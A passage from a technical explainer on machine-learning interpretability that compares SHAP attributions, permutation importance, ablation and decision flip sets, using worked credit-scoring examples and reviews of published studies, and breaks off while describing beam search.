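If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the covariance is zero and the permutation importance is twice the variance of the group's contribution, which is Gregorutti and colleagues' result. That variance is also the average squared Shapley value of the group. An analyst can therefore convert a permutation importance into the units of the score by halving it and taking the square root. An importance of 8 corresponds to attributions with a typical size of 2.

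Retrained ablation gives the same ranking here, because with the best possible models its values are half the permutation importances.

The covariance term matters when a model has learned something false. If a model gives a group twice its correct weight, the covariance is minus half the variance, which halves the group's permutation importance. If the group has no real effect on the outcome, its permutation importance on new cases is zero, but its attributions and one-step drops stay just as large.

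### A reversal that involves no error

Even when every condition holds, a local and a global measure can rank two groups in opposite orders. Suppose the contributions of account transactions have a standard deviation of 2 and those of the bureau record have a standard deviation of 1. Their permutation importances are then 8 and 2. For an applicant whose transactions contribute exactly the average amount and whose bureau record contributes two standard deviations more than average, the SHAP attribution and the one-step drop are both 0 for the transactions and 2 for the bureau record.

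If the two contributions are independent and normally distributed, the bureau record has a larger absolute attribution than the transactions for about 30% of applicants, even though its permutation importance is only a quarter as large. Averaged over many applicants, the absolute attributions are about 1.6 for the transactions and 0.8 for the bureau record, which is the same order that permutation importance gives.

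The result of zero for the transactions also depends on using the mean as the baseline. A broken feed that fills those columns with zeros instead could still lower the score a lot.

### When either group is enough, and when both are necessary

Interactions between groups cause more interesting disagreements. Consider two groups, each either present (1) or absent (0), and two possible models. In the OR model, the score is 1 if at least one group is present. In the AND model, it is 1 only if both are. The case to explain has both groups, and the baseline is 0. For permutation importance, assume that across all cases each group is present half of the time, independently of the other, and that the true outcome equals the score. These are the results for either one of the two groups, with an irrelevant group for comparison:

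| Measure | OR | AND | Irrelevant group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One-step drop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise when added alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first group added raises the score to 1 under OR, and the last group added does so under AND. Each group is first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so the Shapley values are the same under OR and AND.

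Shuffling changes a group's value in half of the cases. Under OR, that changes the score only when the other group is absent, and under AND only when it is present. Each condition holds half of the time, so permutation importance is 0.25 in both models. This equality depends on how often the groups are present. If each were present in 90% of cases, the importance would be 0.018 under OR and 0.162 under AND.

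One-step ablation can distinguish a model that needs both groups (AND) from one that needs only one of the two (OR), but it can't distinguish OR from irrelevance. If removing each group separately causes no drop, the model may ignore both groups or may fail completely without them. An engineer can find out which by removing both together or by adding each group alone to an otherwise empty case.

Under OR, the drop of 0 is consistent with the importance of 0.25 because they describe different cases. All of the 0.25 comes from cases in which the other group is absent. In cases that have both groups, as this one does, shuffling one of them never changes the score. An analyst who has kept the individual terms of the permutation estimate can check this.

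With more groups, the attributions understate the joint effect further. If five groups together determine the entire score and any one of them is enough for a score of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.2, a one-step drop of 0 and, under the same assumptions as in the table, a permutation importance of 0.03.

For two groups, the Shapley value is the average of the one-step drop and the rise when the group is added alone. If the drop is smaller than the Shapley value, the groups therefore partly substitute for each other, and if it is larger, they reinforce each other. With three or more groups, the comparison shows only a net tendency, because a group may substitute for one and reinforce another.

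In the running example, the drops in the score of 11, 11 and 20 are all larger than the Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10 because C multiplies the effect of A and B. For the decision, however, A and B are substitutes because either is enough for approval. The way groups interact can therefore differ between the score and the decision.

Comparing these measures can also correct a published interpretation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how much each language-model agent contributes to a team's work. In one case, the Shapley and leave-one-out scores were 3 and 0 for one agent, 11 and 8 for a second, and 0 and 0 for a third. The paper presents this as a case where leave-one-out fails without any redundancy. But if the third agent never contributes and an empty team is worth 0, the scores imply that the first agent is worth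 6 alone, the second 14 alone, and the two together also 14. The second agent supplied everything that the first did, so the case does involve redundancy.

### Redundancy in the data and redundancy in the model

Redundancy means that one group can supply what another supplies, so losing either alone changes little. It can exist in the data without existing in the trained model. In the earlier example, the tax record and the salary payments always agree. Half of the applicants have a high income (1), the rest have a low one (0), and the baseline is 0. The table compares three models that use the two sources differently. The local results are for an applicant with a high income, and permutation importance assumes that the true outcome equals the score. In each pair, the number for the tax record comes first.

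| Income used by the model | One-step drop | Group Shapley value | Permutation importance | Retrained ablation | Drop when both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax record only | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two sources | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Higher of the two sources | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

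When both sources work, all three models give every applicant the same score, so their predictions can't distinguish them. Retrained ablation can't either, because it gives zero for each source when a retrained model can get income from the other. If the tax record fails, this applicant's score falls to 0 in the model that uses only that record and to 0.5 in the model that averages the two sources. It stays at 1 in the model that takes the higher value, the only one that makes use of the redundancy. A result of zero for both sources under retrained ablation is therefore not evidence that a deployed model will keep working if one of them fails.

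A simulation by Au and colleagues shows how large the gap between the measures can be in a model trained on near-duplicate groups. They generated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten inputs each. The original group contained slightly noisy versions of a random signal U. The near-copy group contained the same inputs with a tiny amount of added noise. The independent group contained noisy versions of an unrelated signal V. The outcome was 2U + V plus a little noise. They fitted a support vector machine, which can learn nonlinear relationships, and averaged the results over ten-fold cross-validation.

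| Measure (squared error) | Original group | Near-copy | Independent group | Expected if the model splits U equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 | 2, 2 and 2 |
| Shapley value of the loss | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 | 4, 4 and 2 |
| Retrained ablation | −0.01 | −0.00 | 1.01 | 0, 0 and 1 |

The last column shows values calculated for an additive model that takes half of U's effect from each copy. They are fairly close to most of the measured values, so the support vector machine plausibly learned to split the effect equally. In such a model, shuffling both copies together would raise the loss by 8, twice the sum of the increases from shuffling each separately. Permutation importance correctly ranked the copies above the independent group but understated how much the model depended on their shared signal.

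Retraining reversed the ranking and made the independent group look like the only useful one, although U has twice the weight of V in the outcome. Au and colleagues also built models in 100 random subsamples by adding the most useful remaining group at each step. The original group came first 46 times and the near-copy 54 times. The independent group always came second, and adding it reduced the average squared error from about 1.2 to 0.2. Adding the remaining copy then lowered the error by more than a threshold of 0.001 in only 15 subsamples.

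Au and colleagues suggest that retraining may be preferable when groups are correlated, because permutation can give misleading results in that case. This is good advice for someone deciding which data to buy, as long as they don't conclude from the two zeros that both copies can be dropped, which would raise the loss by about 4.

A similar gap appears in real data. Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2021), in *What Is the Price of Data?*, predicted the prices of commercial data products from ten groups of features, such as the product's description, volume and delivery method. They compared retrained ablation with group Shapley values based on the accuracy of the price model. For a random forest trained on all products, the ten Shapley values add up to 0.825 and the ten ablation results to only 0.187. The group for add-ons and limitations had a Shapley value of 0.055, but removing it lowered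 accuracy by only 0.001. Azcoitia and colleagues explain that the algorithms infer missing features from others, and report seeing this with add-ons, category labels and product descriptions.

Volume and description were the most important groups for the random forest by both measures. The measures differed sharply on descriptions for a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts a price from the most similar products. Descriptions had a Shapley value of 0.176, the second highest of the ten, but removing them improved the model slightly, by 0.020. Substitution alone can't explain an improvement. The descriptions supplied up to 2,000 word columns, which may have made it harder for the model to find products that were similar in more relevant ways.

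### A large attribution for a dispensable input

A group with a large attribution can be dispensable for reasons other than redundancy. González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, studied mutated protein fragments, called peptides, that appear on tumor cells. Makers of personalized cancer vaccines want to know which of these peptides will trigger an immune response. In the dataset, 129 of the 199 peptides did. The inputs included the gene each peptide came from and its HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide to immune cells.

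González trained twelve types of model and computed each input's mean absolute SHAP value as a share of the total. In five types that learn a separate weight for each category, such as logistic regression, the gene's share was 68.7% to 81.7% and the HLA allele's was 8.4% to 14.3%. In six tree-based types, the gene's share was at most 3.7% and the HLA allele's was 36.9% to 59.7%.

Retraining supported the tree-based models. Without the gene, the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy rates for the two classes, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.719 to 0.714, and accuracy improved for six of the twelve types. Removing the HLA allele as well lowered the average to 0.629 and reduced accuracy for every type. However, linear discriminant analysis, the model with the largest attribution for the gene, lost the most accuracy without it, falling from 0.760 to 0.713. This drop may be chance,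 because the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.100 across the five test sets.

The likely cause is that the 199 peptides came from 173 genes. A model with a separate weight for each gene mostly learns that weight from a single peptide, so it can partly memorize the outcome. To test this explanation, González used a shuffled-label control:

1. Compute each input's share of the total SHAP value.
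2. Shuffle the categories among the cases and leave the outcomes in place. Each gene keeps its frequency but loses any link to the outcome.
3. Train the model again on the altered data and recompute the shares.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, five in this study, and divide the real share by the average shuffled share.

The procedure resembles permutation importance, except that the model trains on the shuffled column. It can therefore memorize meaningless categories, just as it may have memorized real ones. A ratio near 1 means that the real column scored no higher than a meaningless one would.

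For the gene, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.04 in four of the five models with a weight per gene. The fifth, a support vector machine, had a ratio of 1.45, but González draws no conclusion from that value because the model's shuffled runs varied implausibly little. For the HLA allele, the ratio in the tree-based models ranged from 2.31 to 4.30.

The control shows convincingly that the gene's large share is not evidence of biological importance, but it doesn't show that SHAP described the models wrongly. González computed the SHAP values for the same 199 peptides that the models were fitted to. For these peptides the models did rely on the gene, just as the model in the earlier example relied on memorized customer numbers. The additive formula also predicts large attributions with no gain in accuracy on new cases.

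The tree-based models' low shares also don't prove that those models learned that the gene was useless. The decision tree had to keep at least five peptides on each side of a split, and only one gene appeared that often, so it was almost impossible for the tree to use the gene.

A useful input can also have a ratio near 1. In linear discriminant analysis, none of the seven inputs, including the HLA allele, had a larger SHAP share than its shuffled version. Yet after the gene was removed, also removing the allele lowered that model's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. González shuffled all the categorical columns together and compared shares that must add up to 100%. The gene accounted for most of the total in both the real and the shuffled runs, so the allele's share could change only a little. Shuffling one column at a time and comparing the SHAP values themselves would make the control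 more informative.

### A ranking that depends on group size

Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, used a much larger dataset to compare summed SHAP values with the effect of removing groups. The data come from the Chinese company Alibaba's cluster of GPUs, the processors used for AI. In 52.7% of about 40 million records, a job received GPUs but never became ready to run. Zhang and Liao trained a model to predict readiness from nine inputs in five groups. They computed absolute SHAP values for 20,000 held-out records and added them up within each group. They also refitted the model without each group and measured how much the AUC fell.

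| Group | Inputs | Share of summed SHAP | Change in AUC without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile | 4 | 38.3% | −0.0328 |
| Duration | 1 | 25.6% | −0.0669 |
| GPU model | 1 | 18.3% | −0.0409 |
| Scheduling and concurrency | 2 | 11.1% | −0.0133 |
| Request size | 1 | 6.8% | −0.0098 |

Job profile had the largest SHAP share but only the third-largest effect on AUC. Zhang and Liao point out that summing absolute values inflates groups with many inputs, and that ablation measures whether other groups can replace the lost information. Either could explain the difference. Job profile contains four inputs, including the type of job, the type of AI model and whether the request is for generative AI, and some of these probably overlap.

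Models trained on a single group reached an AUC of 0.6152 for job profile, 0.6222 for GPU model and 0.6567 for duration. Job profile was the weakest of the three even when no other group could replace it, which is weak evidence that substitution isn't the whole explanation. Group Shapley values would separate the two causes better. If job profile still ranked first, substitution would become the more likely explanation.

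Zhang and Liao base their conclusion only on what the two rankings share, which is that three groups dominate and request size comes last. This is sensible for a broad description, but it would not be enough to decide which of the top three sources to protect first.

### Agreement can also mislead

Two measures can agree with each other and still misrepresent how the inputs affect the outcome. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino compared rankings of inputs with a known truth. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation between two inputs of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit-risk data. They fitted a linear regression, a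 random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, ranked the inputs with SHAP, permutation importance and two other methods, and repeated everything 500 times.

With independent inputs, all the methods recovered the true order of importance almost perfectly. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation with the true order typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means identical order, and some runs gave negative values. Inputs in the true top three were sometimes ranked outside the top ten.

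This is good evidence against using a single ranking to learn what drives an outcome. It is weaker evidence that the measures misdescribe the models, because the test compares the measures' rankings with the formula that generated the data. When inputs are correlated, a flexible model can fit the data well while spreading one input's effect over several others, so a correct description of that model will differ from the formula. Some of the fall may come from the models rather than the measures, since linear models kept the correct order in Hooker and Mentch's simulations.

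SHAP and permutation importance can agree for the wrong reason because they share two weaknesses. Both describe a model that may have learned the wrong relationship, and in their usual forms both evaluate that model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Retrained ablation, or a fixed-model test with a different removal rule, is a more independent check than a second measure with the same weaknesses.

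Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting correlated inputs into groups, such as credit behavior and socioeconomic status, and reporting results by group. Grouping should remove much of the instability within groups, but it does not address correlation between groups, which caused the disagreement in the near-duplicate simulation.

### Passages given to a language model

Language models often answer questions from documents retrieved by a search system, and those documents commonly repeat one another. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Shapley values or leave-one-out scores better identify the documents that matter jointly. They gave three language models ten documents per question and used the log-probability of the model's original answer as the score. For each set size from two to five, they tried removing every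 possible set of documents and found the one whose removal lowered the score most. They then checked how much of that set each method's top-ranked documents covered.

On 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, exact Shapley values found 70% to 80% of the documents in the most damaging set, compared with 52% to 62% for leave-one-out. The gap matters most for larger sets. Picking five of the ten documents at random would find 50% of the set on average, and leave-one-out found only 59% to 61%, while Shapley values found 74% to 78%. For sets of two, where chance is 20%, leave-one-out found 57% to 62%, so it was clearly useful.

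KernelSHAP keeps most of this advantage without an exact calculation. With 32 sampled combinations, it found 67% to 75% of the documents, using about three times as much computation as leave-one-out. Even exact Shapley values missed at least a fifth of the documents on average, because a ranking of individual documents can't fully describe how they act together.

Nematov and colleagues also wrote test questions that closely resemble the OR and AND models. In the first, two documents state that the weather in a fictional country is sunny, and either is enough to answer the question. In the second, one document names the country's capital and another gives the weather there, so answering requires both. Leave-one-out should give low scores to both documents in the first question and high scores to both in the second.

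The leave-one-out failure in *Shapley Context Pruning* also involved duplicated sentences. But the paper's scores come from a small network (about 3 million parameters) trained to rank sentences, so they provide little evidence of how a full language model treats duplicates.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Before interpreting a disagreement, the analyst should check that the settings didn't cause it. The groups, the removal rule and the output should match as far as the measures allow, and the analyst should compare local results with other local results first. Units also differ, since permutation importance under squared error is in squared units of the score. If the disagreement remains, its pattern often suggests a cause. The table below lists the patterns from this section and the easiest useful check for each. Several causes can operate at once, so the check matters more than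 the initial diagnosis.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One-step drop near zero, group Shapley value clearly above zero | Another group can substitute for this one in the fixed model | Remove the group together with each likely substitute |
| One-step drop well above the group Shapley value | The group works mainly in combination with others | Measure what it adds when all other groups are absent |
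| One-step drops near zero for several groups, no Shapley values available | Either substitution or irrelevance | Remove the groups together, or add each one alone |
| High permutation importance, but attribution and drop near zero for one case | The case is close to the baseline, or the group matters mainly for other cases | Try the values that a real outage would insert, and look at the change in each shuffled case |
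| Large attribution and drop for one case, low permutation importance | The case is unusual, the group rarely varies, or its effect on the score doesn't improve accuracy | Compare the model's outputs before and after shuffling, without using the outcomes |
| High permutation importance, retrained ablation near zero | The data contain the same information elsewhere, but the fixed model still uses this group | Retrain without both suspected copies; for outages, rely on tests of the fixed model |
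| Large SHAP value on training cases, retrained ablation near zero, many rare categories | The model has memorized categories | Run the shuffled-label control and measure permutation importance on held-out cases |
| Summed SHAP ranks a group with many columns much higher than other measures do | Unsigned values add up across columns | Compute the group Shapley value |

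## Why a large attribution does not show which groups would change the decision

In the running example, C has the largest group Shapley value (10), the largest one-step drop (20) and the largest permutation importance under squared error (75). Yet removing C never changes the lender's decision about this applicant, because A or B alone is enough for approval. The decision changes only when both A and B are removed, whether or not C is present. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built the example to show that an input can have a large effect on a score and none on the decision based on it.

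### Credit for points the decision doesn't need

Approval takes 1 point, and the applicant has 22. The Shapley value divides all 22 among the groups, including the 21 that the decision doesn't need. To see which points each group gets credit for, split the score into the part up to the threshold and the part above it. By linearity, each group's Shapley value is the sum of its values for the two parts:

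| Part of the score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Above the threshold | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 21 |
| Whole score | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |

C's entire attribution comes from raising scores that have already reached the threshold of 1. C multiplies the points from A and B, so it adds nothing until one of them is present, and by then the applicant already qualifies. Removing only C lowers the score from 22 to 2, which is still above the threshold.

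The points above the threshold still protect the decision against partial failures. C is irrelevant to the decision only when every group is either fully present or fully missing. If A and B each fell to 0.4 instead of disappearing, the score would be 8.8 with C and 0.8 without it, and C would decide the outcome.

### Computing SHAP on the decision

One objection is that the analyst has explained the wrong output. SHAP works on any function that returns a number, so the analyst can set the output to 1 for approval and 0 for denial. In the running example, A and B then get 0.5 each and C correctly gets zero, as in the first row of the table above.

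Fernández-Loría and colleagues show with two further rules that this correction isn't enough. Both rules also approve any applicant who scores at least 1. Under the first, the score is A × B. Under the second, the mixed rule, it is

score = A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC

The mixed rule approves applicants who have all three groups, only A, or only B, and denies everyone else. The table compares the rules for an applicant with all three groups. A flip set is a set of groups such that removing them all changes the decision. It is minimal if removing any smaller set within it would leave the decision unchanged.

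| Rule | SHAP on the decision (A, B, C) | Single removals that change the decision | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | None | {A, B} |
| A × B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A, B | {A}, {B} |
| Mixed rule | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A, B, C | {A}, {B}, {C} |

The attributions are identical, but losing any one group leaves the decision unchanged under the first rule and reverses it under the third. The first two rules make the same decisions as the OR and AND models from the earlier comparison, with C as the irrelevant group. The third, mixed rule is a worse case for SHAP, because C has an attribution of zero but losing it reverses the approval. C turns a denial into an approval when it joins last (+1), turns an approval into a denial when it joins second (−1), and changes nothing when it joins first. These contributions average zero, although only the +1 from joining last describes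 what happens if this applicant loses C.

One-step ablation catches two of these three failures. If the analyst records the decision after each removal, they can distinguish all three rules and see C's role in the mixed rule. But in the running example, no single removal changes the decision, so the results don't identify A and B as a pair. One-step ablation finds every flip set with one member, but no minimal flip set with more than one. It also doesn't show that a second removal can undo the effect of the first. Under the mixed rule, removing C leads to a denial, but removing B as well restores the approval.

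The mixed rule is contrived, since few lenders would approve someone on A alone and then deny them when B arrived. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues found something similar in real data from a veterans' charity that mails donation requests. They combined a model that predicted whether a household would donate with one that predicted how much. For one household selected for a mailing, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the second model, yet this input was in all six minimal flip sets they found. This is only one household, and the SHAP value explained the predicted amount rather than the decision to send the mailing, so averaging may not be the whole cause.

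SHAP on the decision can also be unstable when there are many inputs. In another of their studies, a simulated advertiser used Facebook Likes to target people over 50, and one of its targets was a 34-year-old with 64 Likes. Five SHAP runs, each with 4,100 sampled combinations, gave different sets of three most important pages, and only one page appeared in every set. Getting a consistent answer took eight times as many samples. The instability is less serious than it sounds, because the user was barely over the threshold (42% against 41.1%) and removing any one of at least five pages would have changed the decision, so the order of these nearly tied pages carries little information.

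### The loan study

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared attributions with flip sets on credit decisions, using 71,938 three-year LendingClub loans with an interest rate of 13%. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default from twelve inputs, and simulated a lender that denies credit when the predicted risk exceeds 23%. They then computed SHAP values on the decision for four denied applications, using the mean as the baseline.

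The loan amount had the largest SHAP value in all four cases. For the application labelled Loan 1, replacing the loan amount with the average would reverse the denial. But Loan 1 also had five other minimal flip sets, each containing income and at least one other input. Loan 4 had the same top-ranked inputs as Loan 1 but 15 minimal flip sets, and the two applications shared only one, the loan amount alone.

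In a further test, Fernández-Loría and colleagues allowed only Loan 4's amount and income to vary. Replacing either one would reverse the denial, and SHAP gave each an attribution of 0.5. They then lowered the risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points, so both had to change to reverse the denial. SHAP still gave each 0.5. The applicant couldn't tell from those numbers whether asking for a smaller loan would be enough.

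This is convincing evidence that attributions on the decision leave out something important. It is much weaker evidence against attributions on the score, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the inputs. An analyst could therefore add up the SHAP values on the log-odds for any set of inputs, and the set is a flip set if the total is at least as large as the margin. Lowering the threshold from 23% to 20.5% widens a denied applicant's margin by about 0.15 in log-odds, and the analyst could then see from the same sums that one change no longer suffices.

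When groups interact, adding up their Shapley values does not reliably show whether losing them would reverse the decision. In the running example, the approval has a margin of 21. Losing A and B reverses it, even though their Shapley values add up to only 12. A and C have a higher total, 16, but losing both leaves the approval in place.

The flip sets in the loan study also depend on how the analyst groups the inputs. All the loans have about the same interest rate and duration, so the monthly installment is almost a fixed multiple of the loan amount, and replacing one without the other produces an impossible loan. The upper and lower ends of the applicant's credit-score range are also separate inputs. Merging each of these pairs into one group would reduce the number of minimal flip sets for Loan 1 from six to four.

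Flip sets depend just as much on the removal rule. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced inputs with values predicted from the applicant's other characteristics, Loan 1's only flip set was income alone. A list of flip sets therefore needs to be reported with the groups and removal rule used, as an attribution does.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A group is necessary for a decision if removing it would change the decision. It is sufficient if keeping it preserves the decision whatever happens to the other groups. In the running example, A and B are each sufficient but not necessary, and C is neither. If the score is A × B, A and B are each necessary, but only the two together are sufficient. Under the mixed rule, every group is necessary, and only all three together are sufficient.

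The meaning of "sufficient reason" varies. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the term for something absent whose presence would change the outcome, such as a higher income that would have prevented a denial.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the sufficiency of a set of inputs as the probability that the decision stays the same when the set keeps its values and the other inputs receive replacement values. For a yes/no decision, this is the quantity v(T) in the Shapley formula. A group's Shapley value for the decision is therefore the average gain in sufficiency from adding the group, taken over all orders in which the groups can be added. Removing that group alone, which tests its necessity, supplies only one term of this average, with a weight of 1/G.

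Three studies have run such tests on highly ranked inputs. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, used 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. To measure necessity, they let a search algorithm change only one top-ranked input, to any value, and recorded what share of the requested counterfactuals (altered cases that get a different decision) it found. On the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 inputs, none of the top three inputs scored above 50%, and they often scored below 30%. Changing the inputs outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual.

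That last comparison is biased against the top three because it compares a single input with 17. The scores are also somewhat too low because the algorithm had to find up to eight different counterfactuals, and an input with only two possible values can supply just one, even if changing it always reverses the decision. The results give more support to the order of the ranking, since inputs that SHAP ranked lower generally had lower necessity. The study is good evidence that a top-ranked input often can't change the decision alone, but not that the ranking is uninformative.

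Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, trained four models to predict from 35 attributes whether a potential drilling site contains oil or gas, and computed SHAP rankings for 101 test cases. In two of the four models, the second-ranked attribute was on average more necessary than the first. These two results are hardly independent, because one model was a naive Bayes classifier and the other was a weighted vote in which that classifier had five of the seven votes. The necessity scores were also averages over the dataset, so they don't show whether the top-ranked attribute was necessary for the particular prediction that SHAP explained.

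The results for sufficiency depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Chowdhury and colleagues copied an attribute's value from a case with one prediction into cases with the opposite prediction, and counted how many switched. By this measure, sufficiency followed the SHAP ranking in all four models. Mothilal and colleagues instead held one top-ranked input fixed and tested whether changing the others could still reverse the decision. On two datasets, such changes nearly always could, so sufficiency was close to zero. On the third, LendingClub, the loan grade dominated the predictions, but its sufficiency was still below 20% with the search method designed to find diverse counterfactuals. Low scores are unsurprising, because a single input can rarely guarantee the decision of a model with 8 or 20 inputs.

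Watson and colleagues tested sets of inputs, which is closer to testing joint failure. For 50 credit applicants and 25 emails, they compared SHAP's top-ranked inputs with the most sufficient set of the same size, from one to nine inputs. SHAP's sets were less sufficient at every size, though they could at best have tied because the other sets were chosen for sufficiency. Still, the result shows that the inputs that best sustain a decision together aren't always those with the largest individual attributions.

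### A Shapley value built on sufficiency

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that Shapley values are sound but that SHAP applies them to the wrong function. In one example, a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the score is 1. If x₁ is 0, the score is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the case (1, 1), the score stays at 1 as long as x₁ is kept, whatever the value of x₂. Yet when SHAP fills in missing inputs with draws from the overall distribution, it gives x₁ a value of 0 and x₂ a value of 0.25. Fixing x₁ before x₂ raises the average score from 0.75 to 1, fixing it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

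Their alternative sets v(T) to 1 if keeping the inputs in T fixed guarantees the original prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Adding an input to T can never remove the guarantee, so no negative contributions cancel the positive ones.

This repair solves half of the problem for the three rules above. Under the mixed rule, A, B and C each get 1/3, so C no longer looks irrelevant. But A, B and C still get 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in both the running example and the A × B rule, even though losing A alone changes the decision only under the A × B rule.

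Létoffé and colleagues also compared the repaired rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring the overlap among the top five inputs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits, so their claim of essentially no correlation is too sweeping.

### How far the argument goes

SHAP is meant to explain scores, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge, and they say their argument is not an indictment of the method. If the lender in the running example used the score to set an interest rate, C's large attribution would be useful. But this does not justify the common practice of reading SHAP's ranking as a list of the groups whose failure would change a decision.

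A more practical defense is that attributions help the analyst find flip sets. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air or by surface transport. Replacing the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest with their means changed 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 5.2% for five random inputs. Of the 47 inputs, 38 were yes/no columns for single destination countries, so a random choice was easy to beat. The advantage is still real, and SHAP rankings can reasonably guide the search. But 77.5% of the predictions stayed the same after all five replacements, so the ranking doesn't show when to stop removing inputs.

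SHAP is also not guaranteed to do better than random choice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, SHAP and other methods with the efficiency and linearity properties can fail to beat random guessing at inferring a model's behavior. The proof shows only that this can happen, and the freight study suggests that SHAP often does better in practice.

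Interaction values recover some of what averaging loses. They give each pair of groups a number as well, which measures how much more the two add together than separately, averaged over combinations of the other groups. With three groups, this is the average of the pair's interaction with the third group absent and with it present. Computed on the decision, the interaction values are:

| Rule | A and B | A and C | B and C |
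|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed rule | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three rules are now easy to tell apart. In the running example, the −1 correctly shows that A and B are substitutes, and the mixed rule's nonzero values for C show that C matters.

But interaction values are averages too, so different rules can share them. Suppose one lender approves applicants with at least two of the three groups, and another approves those with an odd number. For an applicant with all three, both rules give every group a Shapley value of 1/3 and every pair an interaction value of 0. Yet removing any one group leads to rejection only under the second rule, and removing any two leads to rejection only under the first. A three-way interaction value would distinguish the rules, but the analyst would then have seven numbers plus the reference value, as many as the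 full table of scores has rows.

When the score is additive across groups, attributions and the margin together identify every set of groups whose removal would flip the decision, provided the attributions are computed on the score with the fixed baseline that will replace the missing groups. When groups interact, they don't identify these sets, and computing attributions on the decision instead of the score doesn't fix this. Cenacchi and colleagues likewise warn that removing the input with the largest attribution may not make the decision collapse fastest. Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model repeatedly can answer a specific question better than many complex attribution methods. For questions about failure, that means removing groups together and checking whether the decision changes.

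## Finding the sets of groups whose removal changes the decision

With more than a few groups, there are too many sets to test every one, so the analyst needs a search procedure. The choice of procedure can change which sets the analyst finds.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes minimal flip sets from smallest ones. A flip set is minimal if it contains no smaller flip set, and smallest if no other flip set has fewer groups. Loan 1 in the LendingClub study had six minimal flip sets, and the smallest was the loan amount alone.

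The flip budget is the number of groups the analyst has removed, following a stated order or search, when the decision first changes. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, call it the switching point. The flip budget is always at least the size of the smallest flip set. If nothing has changed after K removals, Cenacchi and colleagues record K + 1, which means only that this search found no flip set within K removals.

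### Four search procedures

The counts below are model runs with a fixed baseline, excluding the first run on the intact case. G is the number of groups, and K is the largest number of removals to try.

The cheapest procedure removes groups in a fixed order:

1. Rank the groups by one-step drop, group Shapley value or permutation importance.
2. Remove the top group and run the model.
3. Remove the next group as well, without restoring the first, and run the model again.
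4. Continue until the decision changes or K groups are missing.

Ranking by one-step drop takes G calls. The rest of the path takes at most K − 1 more, because the ranking already covers the first removal. A permutation ranking comes from past cases, so each new case needs only K calls. An analyst who has computed exact group Shapley values already has the score for every combination of groups and can read the flip sets from those scores without a search.

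Greedy removal measures the groups again after every step:

1. Remove each group separately and find the one that lowers the margin most.
2. Leave that group out and test each remaining group again.
3. Remove the one that now lowers the margin most, and repeat until the decision changes or K groups are missing.

This takes G + (G − 1) + (G − 2) + …, for K terms. The word "greedy" is ambiguous in this literature. Cenacchi and colleagues call their result a greedy flip budget, but their method is a fixed-order search because their pseudocode ranks the groups once and never measures them again.

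Beam search follows several paths at once. The number of paths, B, is the beam width:

1. Test every single group and keep the B sets that leave the smallest margin.
2. Extend each of these sets by every group it doesn't yet contain, discard duplicates and test the results.
3. Stop if any set changes the decision. Otherwise keep the best B and repeat, up to K groups.

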